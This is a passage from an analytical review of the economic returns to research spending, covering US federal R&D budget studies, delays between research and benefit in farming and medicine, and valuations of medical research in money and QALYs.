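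The health adjustments raise the return because GDP includes little of the value of longer lives. One adjustment removes health research, assumed to be 20% of the total, from the costs, which gives a return for all other research. The other adds a value for being alive to GDP. The BCR is 15.8, as shown in the table, if this value makes up 25% of the enlarged total and grows by 1% a year, and 31.9 if it makes up 50% and grows by 2.5% a year. Jones and Summers call these figures especially speculative.

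They conclude that a cautious estimate is about $5 of benefit per dollar spent, and that it is hard to get an estimate below $4. These are average returns, and the marginal return could be lower.

The benefit-cost ratio (BCR) is also proportional to the share of growth credited to research, which the formula cannot test. Jones and Summers assume that income per person would not grow at all without investment in innovation. This avoids the trouble regressions have in separating cause from correlation.

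| Share of growth credited to research | BCR, research costs only | BCR, with all capital costs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.3 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 7.5% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Jones and Summers defend crediting research with a high share of growth. New companies are one source of innovation outside formal research, but all American venture capital is less than 0.3% of GDP, and adding it to the costs lowers the BCR by only about a tenth. Workers also find better methods through practice. In the best-known examples, such as aircraft manufacturing, this happens after engineers have designed a new product, so Jones and Summers treat the improvement as a delayed benefit of the original research. They accept that some gains may be free, as at the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where productivity rose without any apparent investment, and say it is difficult to know how common such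 cases are. They argue that the returns would still be large even if half of all growth were free.

That is true if research is the only cost. With all capital costs included, crediting half of growth gives a benefit-cost ratio of 2.0. A ten-year delay between the research and the investment lowers it to a little below 2.

Foreign research also complicates the calculation. If the United States alone stopped research for a year, American firms would go on using new discoveries from other countries, so American growth would slow but probably not stop. Jones and Summers respond by treating the G7 countries as one economy, which gives a baseline benefit-cost ratio of 17.6. This accounts for ideas that cross borders within the group but still assumes that all of the group's growth came from its own research.

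## Evidence from unplanned changes in research budgets

Governments do not change research budgets at random. In 2009 Congress gave extra money to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, as part of a package to end a recession. Productivity tends to recover after a recession anyway, so an economist who compared research spending with later productivity might wrongly credit the NIH with part of the recovery. Such a comparison can also understate the benefit of research. When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, Congress spent more on energy research while the higher prices were hurting the economy.

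Neither problem would arise if Congress set the research budget by tossing a coin. Productivity would still rise and fall for many reasons, but they would be unrelated to the coin. Over enough tosses, the average difference in productivity after heads and after tails would be the effect of the money. Economists therefore look for budget changes that resemble a coin toss, and have found some in the history of Congress and others in the rules that agencies use to choose between applicants.

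### Why Congress changed the budget

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, study the whole American economy since the Second World War. They start from appropriations, the laws that allow agencies to spend money, because spending itself is a poor guide to timing. It barely changes for the first year and a half after an appropriation, and firms can anticipate it.

The two economists collected research appropriations for every fiscal year from 1947 to 2019 for five agencies that together account for about 90% of federal research spending: the NIH, NASA, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy. They counted a change as significant if an agency's budget rose by at least 5% in a year or fell by at least 2.5%, after inflation. They found 257 such changes, about two-thirds of them increases. For each one, they read presidential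 budgets and speeches, congressional committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made it.

They excluded 46 of the changes, which they judged to be reactions to the state of the economy. These included the NIH's extra money in 2009, its expiry a year later, the energy research programme of 1974 and some early cuts by the Reagan administration. The other 211 had different motives, such as catching up with the Soviet Union after it launched Sputnik, Nixon's "war on cancer" and the Human Genome Project. They also kept cuts meant to reduce the deficit in the long run.

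The sorting matters very little, because the results are almost the same when all the changes are included. For the same reason, it is not a serious problem that Fieldhouse and Mertens count 218 significant changes rather than 257 in *A Narrative Analysis of Federal Appropriations for Research and Development*.

A harder problem is that a motive unrelated to recessions can still be related to future productivity. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, points out that American politicians may have learned from Sputnik both that they were behind and that space technology worked. If Congress funds fields that are about to advance quickly anyway, the estimated return will be too high. Fieldhouse and Mertens try to correct for this by holding constant past productivity and the share prices of high-tech, manufacturing and health companies, since investors tend to notice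 promising technologies early. That should remove much of the bias, but not the part that comes from things officials knew and investors didn't.

### Fifteen years of responses

The next step is a separate regression for each of the 60 quarters after a budget change:

productivity h quarters later = constant + γₕ × budget change now + effects of past conditions

Here γₕ is the effect on productivity after h quarters, so the 60 values show how the effect changes over 15 years. This method needs no assumption about how long research takes to affect productivity. The results below are for an increase in the nondefence research budget that raises the government's total knowledge stock by 1% at its peak.

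| Measure | Increase | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time researchers | up to 0.5% | years 3 to 8 |
| Patents, weighted by market value | up to 2% | years 7 to 13 |
| New doctorates in science and engineering | just over 1% | around year 10 |
| Output per hour worked | about 0.25% | by year 15 |
| Total factor productivity | about 0.2% | by year 15 |

Productivity does not change noticeably for several years, and the increase is clearly distinguishable from zero only after about year 8. We would expect this order if the money caused the gain: agencies hire researchers, the researchers' work leads to patents, and firms later become more productive. But a technology that was going to succeed without government help could produce a similar sequence, so the order supports a causal explanation without proving it.

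### From a response to a return

Part of the 0.2% gain comes from infrastructure, because states and cities built more schools, roads and sewers after research budgets rose. The value of public structures increased by as much as $1.46 for each extra dollar of government knowledge stock. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtract the effect of this construction, using other economists' estimates of how infrastructure affects productivity. Given the growth in the knowledge stock, they find that an elasticity of 0.11 best explains the rest of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.15.

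The government's knowledge stock averaged about 6% of GDP. Dividing the elasticity of 0.11 by 0.06 gives a return of roughly 180% a year. The two economists also estimate the return directly and get 171%. By that estimate, a dollar of knowledge stock adds $1.71 to output each year, but the stock loses 16% of its value annually.

A return of 171% sounds far better than the 67% that Jones and Summers calculated for all American research. The benefit-cost ratios give a different impression. Suppose the government adds a dollar to the knowledge stock and keeps it there forever by replacing what depreciates. At a 7% discount rate,

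benefits = 1.71 / 0.07 = $24.43

costs = 1 + 0.16 / 0.07 = $3.29

BCR = 24.43 / 3.29 = 7.4

Jones and Summers get a higher ratio, 9.5, at the same discount rate. In their calculation the gains from research never fade, while in this one they shrink by 16% a year. The two percentages are therefore weak evidence that public research is a better investment than private research. It might still be better, because on average 34 cents of each federal nondefence research dollar goes to basic research, compared with 6 cents of each private dollar, and basic research probably has larger spillovers.

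The published range of 140 to 210% is the spread of the best estimates under different assumptions, not a margin of error. The uncertainty around each estimate is much wider.

| Budget changes used | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nondefence, economic motives excluded | 171% | 107% to 222% |
| The same, without NASA | 160% | 62% to 401% |
| All nondefence changes | 158% | 104% to 208% |
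| First row, with defence research estimated separately | 168% | 23% to 320% |
| The same, without NASA | 684% | below −200% to above 500% |

Fieldhouse and Mertens rightly regard the last estimate as unreliable and leave it out of their range, but it shows how much the precision depends on NASA, whose budget had some of the largest changes of the whole period. When they drop five-year stretches of data one at a time, the result weakens most without the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the space race began. Productivity rises by about the same amount with or without NASA. But if a few of the 257 budget changes account for most of the precision, the data contain much less information than a sample of that size normally would.

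In the 2023 versions of their paper, Fieldhouse and Mertens reported returns of 150–300% and attributed a quarter of business productivity growth since the Second World War to government research. By November 2024, they had lowered the returns to 140–210% and the share to a fifth, and they kept both figures in the December 2025 version.

Two changes in method probably explain some of the revision. The December 2023 version first removed from each nondefence budget change the part that moved with defence budgets, while the latest version does this only as a check. The earlier test for NASA's influence removed only the space budgets of 1958 to 1963 and gave an elasticity of 0.14, while the later one removes NASA altogether and gives 0.11. Even an elasticity of 0.14 converts to a return of less than 250%, so the old figure of 300% probably came from the direct method. The main elasticity fell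 only from 0.12 to 0.11, so the top of the range was less robust than the main estimate, and the 300% figure is no longer sound to cite.

All of these returns include only American gains. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* that the worldwide return on American nondefence research is about twice the domestic return, but they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

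### Military research

The results for defence research are less clear. After an increase in the defence research budget, productivity rises slightly between years 2 and 8, then declines. The long-run change is not distinguishable from zero, and the estimated elasticity ranges from −0.13 to 0.20, depending on the method. Fieldhouse and Mertens conclude that they cannot tell whether the spillovers are positive or negative, or how large they are.

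Secrecy is one likely reason for small spillovers, since other firms cannot build on classified work. Another is that, from 1956 to 2020, 86% of federal defence research money went to development, mostly of weapons, and only 3% to basic research. Fifteen years may also be too short a period for spillovers to appear. The internet and GPS began as military projects and took longer than that to change how most businesses worked.

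Clancy describes a study of rich countries by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, which found that a permanent 1% increase in defence research in an industry eventually raised that industry's productivity modestly, by about 0.08%. But countries that spend more on defence research also tend to spend more on other research, so part of that gain may come from civilian programmes.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, try to infer the return on defence research from the returns on other research. If all research earns 67%, private research 55% and nondefence public research 171%, then defence research must earn about 10% for the weighted average to equal 67%. Using 140% or 210% for nondefence research changes the answer to 34% or −22%. The calculation combines returns estimated by three different methods, and Fieldhouse and Mertens say it needs "a grain of salt".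 It is more useful for checking that the other three figures are consistent, but this check is weak because almost any defence return would be compatible with the direct evidence.

### Funding the CHIPS and Science Act in full

The same paper applies the estimates to a decision Congress still had to make. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised large increases in research funding at the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy's Office of Science. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later, and Congress soon began providing less than the Act allowed.

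Fieldhouse and Mertens compare full funding with the budgets expected before the Act. Full funding would have increased the agencies' spending by $33 billion over ten years, in 2012 prices. After allowing for depreciation, the government's knowledge stock would have peaked in 2028 at almost 2% above its previous path. Multiplying this increase by the elasticity of 0.11 gives a productivity gain of 0.19%, worth about $41 billion of output in that year, which is more than the cost of the whole programme.

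That figure covers only the direct effect and leaves out any delay between an agency paying for research and the research raising productivity. Using the 15-year responses, which include that delay and the extra public construction, the two economists find a gain of 0.2 to 0.4% from about the eighth year. With 16% depreciation, the direct gain shrinks to about 0.05% after 15 years, because the extra funding is temporary.

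Both calculations assume that the new money would earn the average return of the past 75 years. That average may be a poor guide to the future, as Fieldhouse and Mertens acknowledge, because semiconductor research in the 2020s may have little in common with the research behind the moon landing.

In three rounds of deficit reduction since 1988, research accounted for an average of 26% of the yearly spending cuts, but most of the loss fell on defence research, and nondefence research budgets mostly grew. The estimates imply that if Congress cut nondefence research next time, productivity would fall by more than in earlier rounds. This assumes that a cut reduces productivity by as much as an equal increase raises it, although a laboratory that closes may be harder to replace than one that never opened.

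### Firms that work on the same technology

A single country over seven decades is a small sample. Dyèvre (2024), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, gets a larger one by studying individual firms. In Clancy's example, a solar firm holds patents in the same category as the Department of Energy does in the years when it is working on solar power. Dyèvre uses the overlap between their patents to measure how relevant the department's research is to that firm. He then tests whether solar firms do better after public solar research increases, and whether drug firms do better after public health research increases.

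Using a little over 7,000 observations, he found that a 1% increase in relevant government research raised a firm's productivity by 0.023% to 0.025% after five years. To reduce the risk of reverse causation, he left out defence contractors and aerospace firms, whose sales depend directly on government spending. He also estimated that the decline in public research explains about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth since 1950. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that it explains a fifth to a quarter of the slowdown after the 1960s.

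The 0.024% effect is small, but it comes from only a 1% increase in research. Clancy compares it with American growth in income per person of 1.8% a year. If research caused all of that growth, as Jones and Summers assume, then 1% more research of every kind should add about 0.018%. Dyèvre's estimate of 0.024% is higher, even though it covers government research alone. The comparison skips several steps, and Clancy warns against taking it too seriously, but it suggests that the firm-level result is at least as favourable to public research as the economy-wide calculation.

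Dyèvre's estimate may still be too low, because overlapping patents miss a firm that benefits from research in a different field.

### Grants close to the funding line

Research grant competitions are close to random for applicants near the funding cutoff. Applicants who just win a grant are usually very similar to those who just miss, so a large difference in what happens to them afterwards is probably an effect of the money.

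Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied Department of Energy grants to small firms by comparing winners with firms that had ranked just too low to win. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, an award roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital and also led to significantly more patents. This is strong evidence that the grants helped the firms that received them, but weaker evidence about the return to society, because some of the venture capital might otherwise have gone to a competitor.

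Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, looked for benefits outside the laboratories that received the money. They used a quirk of the NIH's funding rules. Panels of scientists score applications by field, but each NIH institute then funds its own applications in order of score until its budget runs out. Of two equally good applications, one may therefore be funded and the other rejected because the first went to an institute with more money or weaker competition. As a result, some areas of research receive more funding than others for reasons unrelated to their promise.

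The four economists linked grants to the scientific papers they produced, and the papers to the patents that cited them. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, or about one additional patent for every $3.7 million. Whether that is a good return depends on what the patents are worth, and most of the value of drug patents comes from a small number of them.

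Measuring only patents can make a funding cut appear to have increased innovation. Fieldhouse and Mertens describe a study by Babina and colleagues of sudden cuts to federal funding in particular fields at 22 universities. Researchers whose fields lost money published less and started fewer high-tech companies, but they produced more patents, and the additional patents were cited less often. Private money had partly replaced the federal grants, and it came with different incentives.

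Results from a funding line are also limited to projects that almost failed to get money, in one agency, at the budget it had at the time. The comparison leaves out the best projects, which would have been funded anyway. It cannot show what would happen if the budget doubled, or whether the same rules would work in a field with fewer good researchers. Geography can limit a study in a similar way. Kantor and Whalley found that NASA contracts during the moon programme raised manufacturing output in the counties that received them but had no lasting local productivity spillovers. Fieldhouse and Mertens note that this design could not detect benefits to the rest of the country.

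In *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Azoulay and colleagues (2025) considered a much larger change. They identified the past grants with the weakest scores, which the NIH would probably not have funded with 40% less money, and looked for links between those grants and drugs approved since 2000. More than half of the drugs had patents that cited research from the grants, but far fewer had patents that came directly from the grants.

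This study traces links and does not measure a causal effect. A company may cite a paper it could have managed without, and another funder might have paid for the same work. However, direct links are probably too strict a test. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite an earlier finding that about 7% of NIH grants lead directly to a patent within 15 years, while about 33% produce work that a patent cites. Neither percentage counts cases where a scientist trained on an NIH grant and then took that knowledge to a drug company.

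## Measurements of the delay between spending and benefit

Research spending usually takes years to produce its full benefit. Scientists need time to produce a finding, users need time to adopt it, and the benefit then grows for years as more people use it. *Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008) describes these delays for a new crop variety. Breeding and testing take 5 to 10 years or longer, with no benefit during that time. Farmers often need another 5 to 10 years to learn about the variety and try it on their own land. The benefit peaks 15 to 25 years after the first spending, then declines as pests adapt or better varieties appear.

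The delays have different causes, so a larger research grant may speed up a finding without speeding up its adoption. In Britain, cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, spread slowly because the National Health Service had too few trained therapists, a shortage that more trials would not have solved.

### Fitting a curve to farm data

For a whole industry, economists usually estimate the total delay rather than its parts. When they build a knowledge stock, they give a weight to each past year's spending, and the pattern of these weights, called a distributed lag, shows the delay. A regression cannot reliably estimate a separate weight for each of 50 years, because research budgets change slowly and spending 20 years ago looks much like spending 21 years ago. Economists therefore assume that the weights follow a curve with only a few adjustable parameters.

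In their study of 48 American states, Alston and colleagues used a gamma curve, which rises slowly to a single peak and then falls away. In their preferred version, the weight on spending k years ago is proportional to

(k + 1)^9 × 0.7^k

The first part grows with time and the second shrinks by 30% a year. Their product peaks at year 24, and the economists cut it off at year 50. The table compares this curve with the one usually assumed in studies of industry, in which knowledge takes effect immediately and loses 15% of its value each year.

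| Years after spending | Effect as share of peak, farm curve | Effect as share of peak, 15% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 44% |
| 10 | 9% | 20% |
| 15 | 45% | 9% |
| 24 | 100% | 2% |
| 35 | 53% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 6% | 0.03% |

By the end of year 10, about 1% of the total effect has occurred under the farm curve, compared with 83% under the industrial assumption.

The long tail is plausible because breeders use old varieties as parents of new ones, so research can keep producing benefits after farmers stop planting the variety it first produced. Pioneer 2375, a wheat released in 1989, has 133 documented entries in its family tree, 31 of them from before 1920.

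The evidence for a long delay is much stronger than the evidence for a peak at exactly 24 years. The best of the 64 curves that Alston and colleagues tried fitted the data almost equally well. When they used a model linear in spending instead of logarithms, the peak moved to year 13, though that model fitted worse. Other work also supports a long delay. *Agricultural R&D Lags from a Dual Perspective* reports a very similar curve using a different estimation method, and Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, again prefer a 50-year gamma curve, with a benefit-cost ratio of 18. But all of this evidence comes from American farming, and the same economists produced much of it.

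Alston and colleagues call the industrial models "fundamentally implausible" because they leave no time for doing the research or adopting the results. *Slow Magic* (Alston, Pardey and colleagues, 2023) again contrasts farm and industrial models. The criticism that the industrial models assume benefits start immediately is hard to answer. Their 15% depreciation rate is also poorly established, since estimates from five studies of particular industries range from −11% to 52% a year.

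Industry research may still produce benefits sooner than public farm research. The economist Chavas, quoted by his university's agriculture college, UW–Madison CALS, says private agricultural research has its strongest effect after 5 to 10 years and public research after 15 to 25. Even so, Fieldhouse and Mertens found that patents rose 7 to 13 years after the budget changes they studied, and that productivity clearly rose only after about year 8, which is hard to reconcile with an immediate peak. Their results stop at year 15, so they cannot confirm a peak at year 24.

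### Why a short lag can raise the return

Until fairly recently, most studies of agricultural research assumed that research affected productivity for less than 20 years, often because the data did not go back further. Studies that do this credit recent spending with the results of older work. *Attribution and other problems in assessing the returns to agricultural R&D* (Alston and Pardey, 2001) lists this among the errors that distort published estimates of returns.

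Suppose an agency spends $10 million every year and each dollar adds $10 to farm output 25 years later. Output is then $100 million higher every year. An economist who allows a delay of at most ten years will credit that gain to spending from ten years ago. The economist will get the benefit per dollar right but date it 15 years too early.

| Case | Benefit per dollar | IRR | BCR at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
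| True delay of 25 years | $10.00 | 9.6% | 4.8 |
| Assumed delay of 10 years, steady budget | $10.00 | 25.9% | 7.4 |
| Assumed delay of 10 years, budget growing 3.8% a year | $5.72 | 19.0% | 4.3 |

The last row uses the actual growth rate, after inflation, of American public spending on farm research from 1889 to 2006. Because the budget has grown, spending ten years ago was larger than spending 25 years ago, so the same gain is divided by a larger amount. The IRR is still about double its true value, but the BCR is now slightly too low.

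This may be partly why Alston and colleagues got mixed results when they forced shorter lags onto the 48-state data. The BCR rose in some versions of the model but not in others, and they could not fully explain why. The evidence of an upward bias is better for the rate of return. *Dynamics in the creation and depreciation of knowledge* (Alston, Craig and Pardey, 1998) reports that conventional restrictions would have given a much higher return from the same data.

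### Where the 17 years comes from

Clinical guidelines recommend treatments to doctors and cite the studies behind each recommendation. The age of those studies when a guideline is published is an estimate of the delay between a medical finding and its official acceptance.

*Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research* examined 3,237 papers cited in 22 guidelines on conditions such as arthritis and found that the papers were nine years old on average. It added three years for the time from funding to publication and four for the time from recommendation to better health, for a total delay of 16 years. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* found an average age of eight years and a total delay of 15. In both studies, the seven added years are a rougher estimate than the age of the papers. The method probably also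 understates the delay for basic research, because a guideline is more likely to cite a recent trial than the decades-old biology behind it.

The delay people quote most often is 17 years. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found that several sources had reached this number by measuring different things. The table lists three of those sources, then other measurements from the review.

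| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Original research | Use in practice | 17 |
| Oldest of four generations of papers on newborn care | Newest generation | 13 to 21 |
| Discovery of a drug | Sale | 10 to 17 |
| Publication | British guideline | 8 (median), up to 49 |
| Start of clinical testing | American approval of a drug | 7.5 |
| Registration of an AIDS trial | Publication | 5.5 (median) |

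The figure in the top row comes from Balas and Boren, who added up averages from separate studies of each stage. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and Morris and colleagues calculate that using that range gives a total of 17 to 23 years. In the newborn-care study, Grant and colleagues traced five medical advances back through the papers they cited, and three took 17 years. For drugs, the average is 12 years and the top of the range is 17.

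Morris and colleagues ask whether the agreement is a coincidence. One explanation they suggest is that citation indexes and people's memories cover only a limited period, which limits how long a delay studies can measure. If so, the true average could be longer. Either way, 17 years is a poor forecast for a particular project.

### Following one treatment from start to finish

Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, reconstructed the histories of seven treatments and health policies. For each, they measured the time from "discovery", when researchers had defined a clear treatment and chosen it for testing, until Britain began to introduce the treatment widely. Some of the dates are estimates.

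| Case | Discovery to human research | Human research to first review of the evidence | Review to policy statement | Policy to wide use | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, a heart drug | 3 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Olanzapine, an antipsychotic | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Screening for abdominal aneurysms | 0 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| CBT for depression | 15 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |
| CBT for schizophrenia | 17 | 23 | 0 | 8 | 48 |

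All of these totals are longer than 17 years. Hanney and colleagues expected this, because a guideline study averages over many papers, including recent ones, while a case history goes back to the beginning of a single treatment. The choice of end point can affect the total just as much. A ban on television advertising came 26 years after the first evidence that smoking causes ill health, and a wider ban on tobacco advertising came 54 years after it.

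The rules for dividing the time into stages also affect the results. The stages of research overlap, so Hanney and colleagues ended each one when the next began. An early study of aneurysm screening started in 1984 and reported in 1991, but a larger trial was already under way in 1989, so they counted five years for the early study instead of seven.

Seven cases are too few to show how long medical research usually takes, and the researchers chose them partly because information was available. The cases do show that different treatments were slow at different stages. The two drugs spent most of their time in human trials, while a funder who wanted to speed up CBT for depression could have worked on almost any stage.

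### The cost of eight more years

If a benefit of £1 million arrives in year 25 instead of year 17, its present value is divided by (1 + r)^8.

| Discount rate | Present value, year 17 | Present value, year 25 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | £776,000 | £689,000 | 11% |
| 3.5% | £557,000 | £423,000 | 24% |
| 10% | £198,000 | £92,000 | 53% |

The reduction depends only on the eight extra years, so a move from year 2 to year 10 would have the same percentage effect.

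The IRR depends on the delay too, so uncertainty about the delay makes the IRR uncertain. Morris and colleagues cite a study of British research on heart disease in which the health benefits alone earned 9% a year with a delay of 17 years. The return was 13% with a delay of 10 years and 6% with a delay of 25.

Even a correct average delay can give the wrong present value. If half of a £1 million benefit arrives in year 5 and half in year 25, the average delay is 15 years. At a 10% discount rate, the two halves are together worth £357,000, while £1 million in year 15 is worth only £239,000. This is because the early half gains more value by arriving ten years before the average than the late half loses by arriving ten years after it. At 3.5% the difference is smaller, with values of £633,000 and £597,000. Real delays do vary this widely. The papers in the cancer guidelines were between 0 and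 88 years old.

### Delays and deadlines

Discounting treats a late finding as worth less than an early one, but still worth having. But some findings are worth little or nothing after a deadline. A vaccine that arrives after a pandemic has ended cannot prevent deaths in that pandemic, although it may help in a later outbreak.

*From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asks how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. At a 3.5% discount rate, the longer wait would reduce the present value of a fixed benefit by about 41%. That calculation would be reasonable for an arthritis treatment, since people will still have arthritis in 17 years, but it would greatly understate the loss for a pandemic vaccine because most of the benefit would have disappeared by then.

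If nobody knows when the deadline will fall, an analyst can multiply the benefit by the chance that it is still available:

present value = benefit × chance that the deadline has not passed / (1 + r)^t

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the opportunity will end. Delaying the finding from year 17 to year 25 then cuts its expected present value by 67% at a 3.5% discount rate, compared with 24% if the opportunity cannot end. For alignment research, estimates of this chance depend on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI systems will reach particular levels of capability.

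When there is a deadline, the average delay can be a very poor guide to a project's expected benefit. A project that is equally likely to take three years or seven has a 50% chance of being useful if the deadline is in five years. If extra money shortened the slow case from seven years to four, the average delay would fall only from 5 years to 3.5, but the project would be certain to finish in time and its expected benefit would double, before discounting.

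A deadline also changes how much testing is worth waiting for. American regulators let companies apply for approval of almost all AIDS drugs without completing large human trials, and Hanney and colleagues cite a study in which HIV drugs had the shortest development times. Patients were dying, and many were willing to accept more risk. Aneurysm screening, by contrast, needed a large trial to find out whether it did more good than harm, because it can lead to serious surgery for men whose aneurysms would never have ruptured. Hanney and colleagues recommend using "elapsed time" for the whole period and keeping "time lag" for delays that somebody could have avoided.

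## Valuations of medical research in money and QALYs

The main benefits of medical research are longer life and better health, so economists valuing it have to put a price on health and decide how much of an improvement research caused. Top-down studies credit research with a share of the total rise in life expectancy. Bottom-up studies add up the gains from particular treatments, while trial-level studies compare the cost of individual clinical trials with the health gained from their results.

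### A share of longer lives

In *The Value of Health and Longevity*, Murphy and Topel (2006) valued the fall in American death rates between 1970 and 2000. They began with a value of a statistical life of $6.3 million, the figure the Environmental Protection Agency used, and treated it as the average for people aged 25 to 55. They used wages and consumption at different ages to work out the value of each year of life. A year was worth over $350,000 at about age 50 and less than half that by age 80. They multiplied these values by the extra years people could expect to live, included future generations, and got a total of $95 trillion.

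Americans also spent far more on health care by 2000, so the two economists subtracted the increase.

| Decade | Value of longer lives | Extra health spending | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | $47.2 trillion | $8.2 trillion | $39.0 trillion |
| 1980s | $24.5 trillion | $14.9 trillion | $9.6 trillion |
| 1990s | $23.6 trillion | $11.6 trillion | $12.0 trillion |
| Total | $95.3 trillion | $34.7 trillion | $60.6 trillion |

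Almost two-thirds of the net gain came from the 1970s. In the 1990s, extra spending on females of every age except newborns exceeded the value of the years they gained. These figures leave out improvements in quality of life, which may be worth even more than the extra years, according to a rough estimate by Murphy and Topel.

These values are not yet returns to research, because people also live longer when they smoke less or breathe cleaner air, and Murphy and Topel do not estimate how much of the gain research caused. Other economists have used very different shares. According to a review in *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research*, in 1979 Mushkin credited research with 20 to 30% of the gain, in 2000 the American report *Exceptional Returns* credited it with about a third, and the consultancy Access Economics used 50% for Australia. The consultancy acknowledged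 that it had no evidence for its figure.

Murphy and Topel's estimated net gain averages about $2 trillion a year over the 30 years. When they wrote, Americans were spending about $60 billion a year on medical research. Dividing whatever share of the gain is attributed to research by that spending gives a crude benefit-cost ratio.

| Share of net gain credited to research | BCR with no delay | BCR with a 17-year delay, at 3.5% |
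|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 33% | 11 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 17 | 9.4 |

On these figures, research would pay for itself even if it caused only a small part of the gain. But the calculation also assumes that research caused the same small part of the extra health spending. If research caused a third of the gain in life expectancy and all of the extra spending, the benefit would be $31.8 trillion and the cost $34.7 trillion, even before counting the cost of the research. That is an extreme assumption, since some of the spending went on older treatments or made life more comfortable without extending it. Still, new treatments are often expensive, and it would be wrong to count the health gains from research without the extra spending it causes.

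The value of a life matters for the same reason. Murphy and Topel say that readers who prefer another value can scale the results. Halving the value halves the $95 trillion but does not change health spending, so the net gain falls by 79%, to about $13 trillion.

The Australian results were closer to break-even. Access Economics reported a BCR of 2.17 in 2008, without subtracting the cost of care. Using Mushkin's share of 20 to 30% instead of 50% would lower the ratio to between 0.9 and 1.3.

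Top-down values are more useful for showing how much a future success would be worth. In a 2003 book, *Measuring the Gains from Medical Research*, Murphy and Topel put the value of a 10% fall in deaths from cancer and heart disease at roughly $10 trillion. In the 2006 paper, they value a 1% fall in cancer deaths alone at about $500 billion. They argue that spending another $100 billion on cancer research and treatment would be worthwhile if it had a one in five chance of achieving this. At those odds, the spending would only break even, and only if deaths fell immediately. If the fall came 17 years later, breaking even would require about a 36% chance of success at a 3.5% discount rate.

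They also show that medical advances make each other more valuable, because someone who survives a heart attack at 60 can benefit from a cancer treatment at 70. They estimate that the fall in death rates since 1970 raised the value of further progress by 18%.

### Adding up treatments

British researchers took the bottom-up approach in a series of studies that began in 2008 with *Medical Research: What's it Worth?*, on cardiovascular disease and mental health. Matthew Glover and colleagues followed it with studies of cancer in 2014 and musculoskeletal disease in 2018. Each study estimates what the British public gained from research funded by the British government and charities.

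The latest of them, *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research*, covers conditions such as arthritis, osteoporosis and back pain. The calculation has seven steps:

1. Add up the research spending. The total for 1978 to 1997 was £1.4 billion in 2013 prices. Some funders kept no records by disease, so the team assumed that 3% of their medical research money went to this field.
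2. Choose the treatments. With the help of experts, the team listed the main changes in care between 1994 and 2013, including new arthritis drugs and shorter hospital stays after hip and knee replacements.
3. Estimate how many patients started each treatment. For drugs, the team divided the National Health Service's (NHS) spending by the cost of a typical course.
4. Multiply the number of patients by the QALYs that each gained, taken from published evaluations. The total was 871,693 QALYs.
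5. Value each QALY at £25,000, which gives £21.8 billion, and subtract the £5.8 billion that the extra care cost. The net benefit was £16.0 billion.
6. Credit 30% of this to British research, because 30% of the papers cited in treatment guidelines had at least one author with a British address. That leaves £4.8 billion.
7. Match each year's benefit with research spending 16 years earlier and solve for the internal rate of return, which was 6.8%.

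The price of a drug is supposed to cover the manufacturer's research, so subtracting the cost of care also accounts for private research spending. This has a large effect on the results. New biological drugs for rheumatoid arthritis gave patients many QALYs, but their makers set prices close to the most that the NHS would accept, and the new rheumatoid drugs as a group had a negative net benefit. Earlier and more intensive use of methotrexate, a cheap older drug, more than made up for this loss. The net benefit of the biological drugs will rise when their patents expire and cheaper copies arrive, but those gains fall outside the period studied.

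Shorter hospital stays, by contrast, saved a lot of money but did not directly improve health. The average stay for a hip replacement fell from 12.7 days in 1999 to 5.7 days in 2013. The wish to save money may have driven the change, but research had shown that patients could go home earlier without harm. Leaving out these savings lowers the return to 5.5%.

The next table gives the three more detailed results, with yearly averages in 2013–14 prices.

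| Disease | Research spending | Net benefit of treatments | Share credited to British research | Return from health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | £133 million | £3,559 million | 17% | 9% |
| Cancer | £290 million | £6,458 million | 17% | 10% |
| Musculoskeletal disease | £70 million | £801 million | 30% | 7% |

The 2008 report also gave a return of 7% for mental health research, but the researchers had less data and less confidence in it.

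The similarity of the returns across such different diseases is weaker evidence than it looks, though Glover and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring. Treatments for musculoskeletal disease produced about £11 of net benefit per pound of research, roughly half as much as the other two fields. The return is still close to theirs partly because British research gets 30% of the credit instead of 17%. The team itself says 30% seems high. Britain produces only 7 to 9% of the world's medical research papers, and about a tenth of the British papers in the guidelines may have had only industry funding. With a share of 20%, the musculoskeletal return falls to 4.5%.

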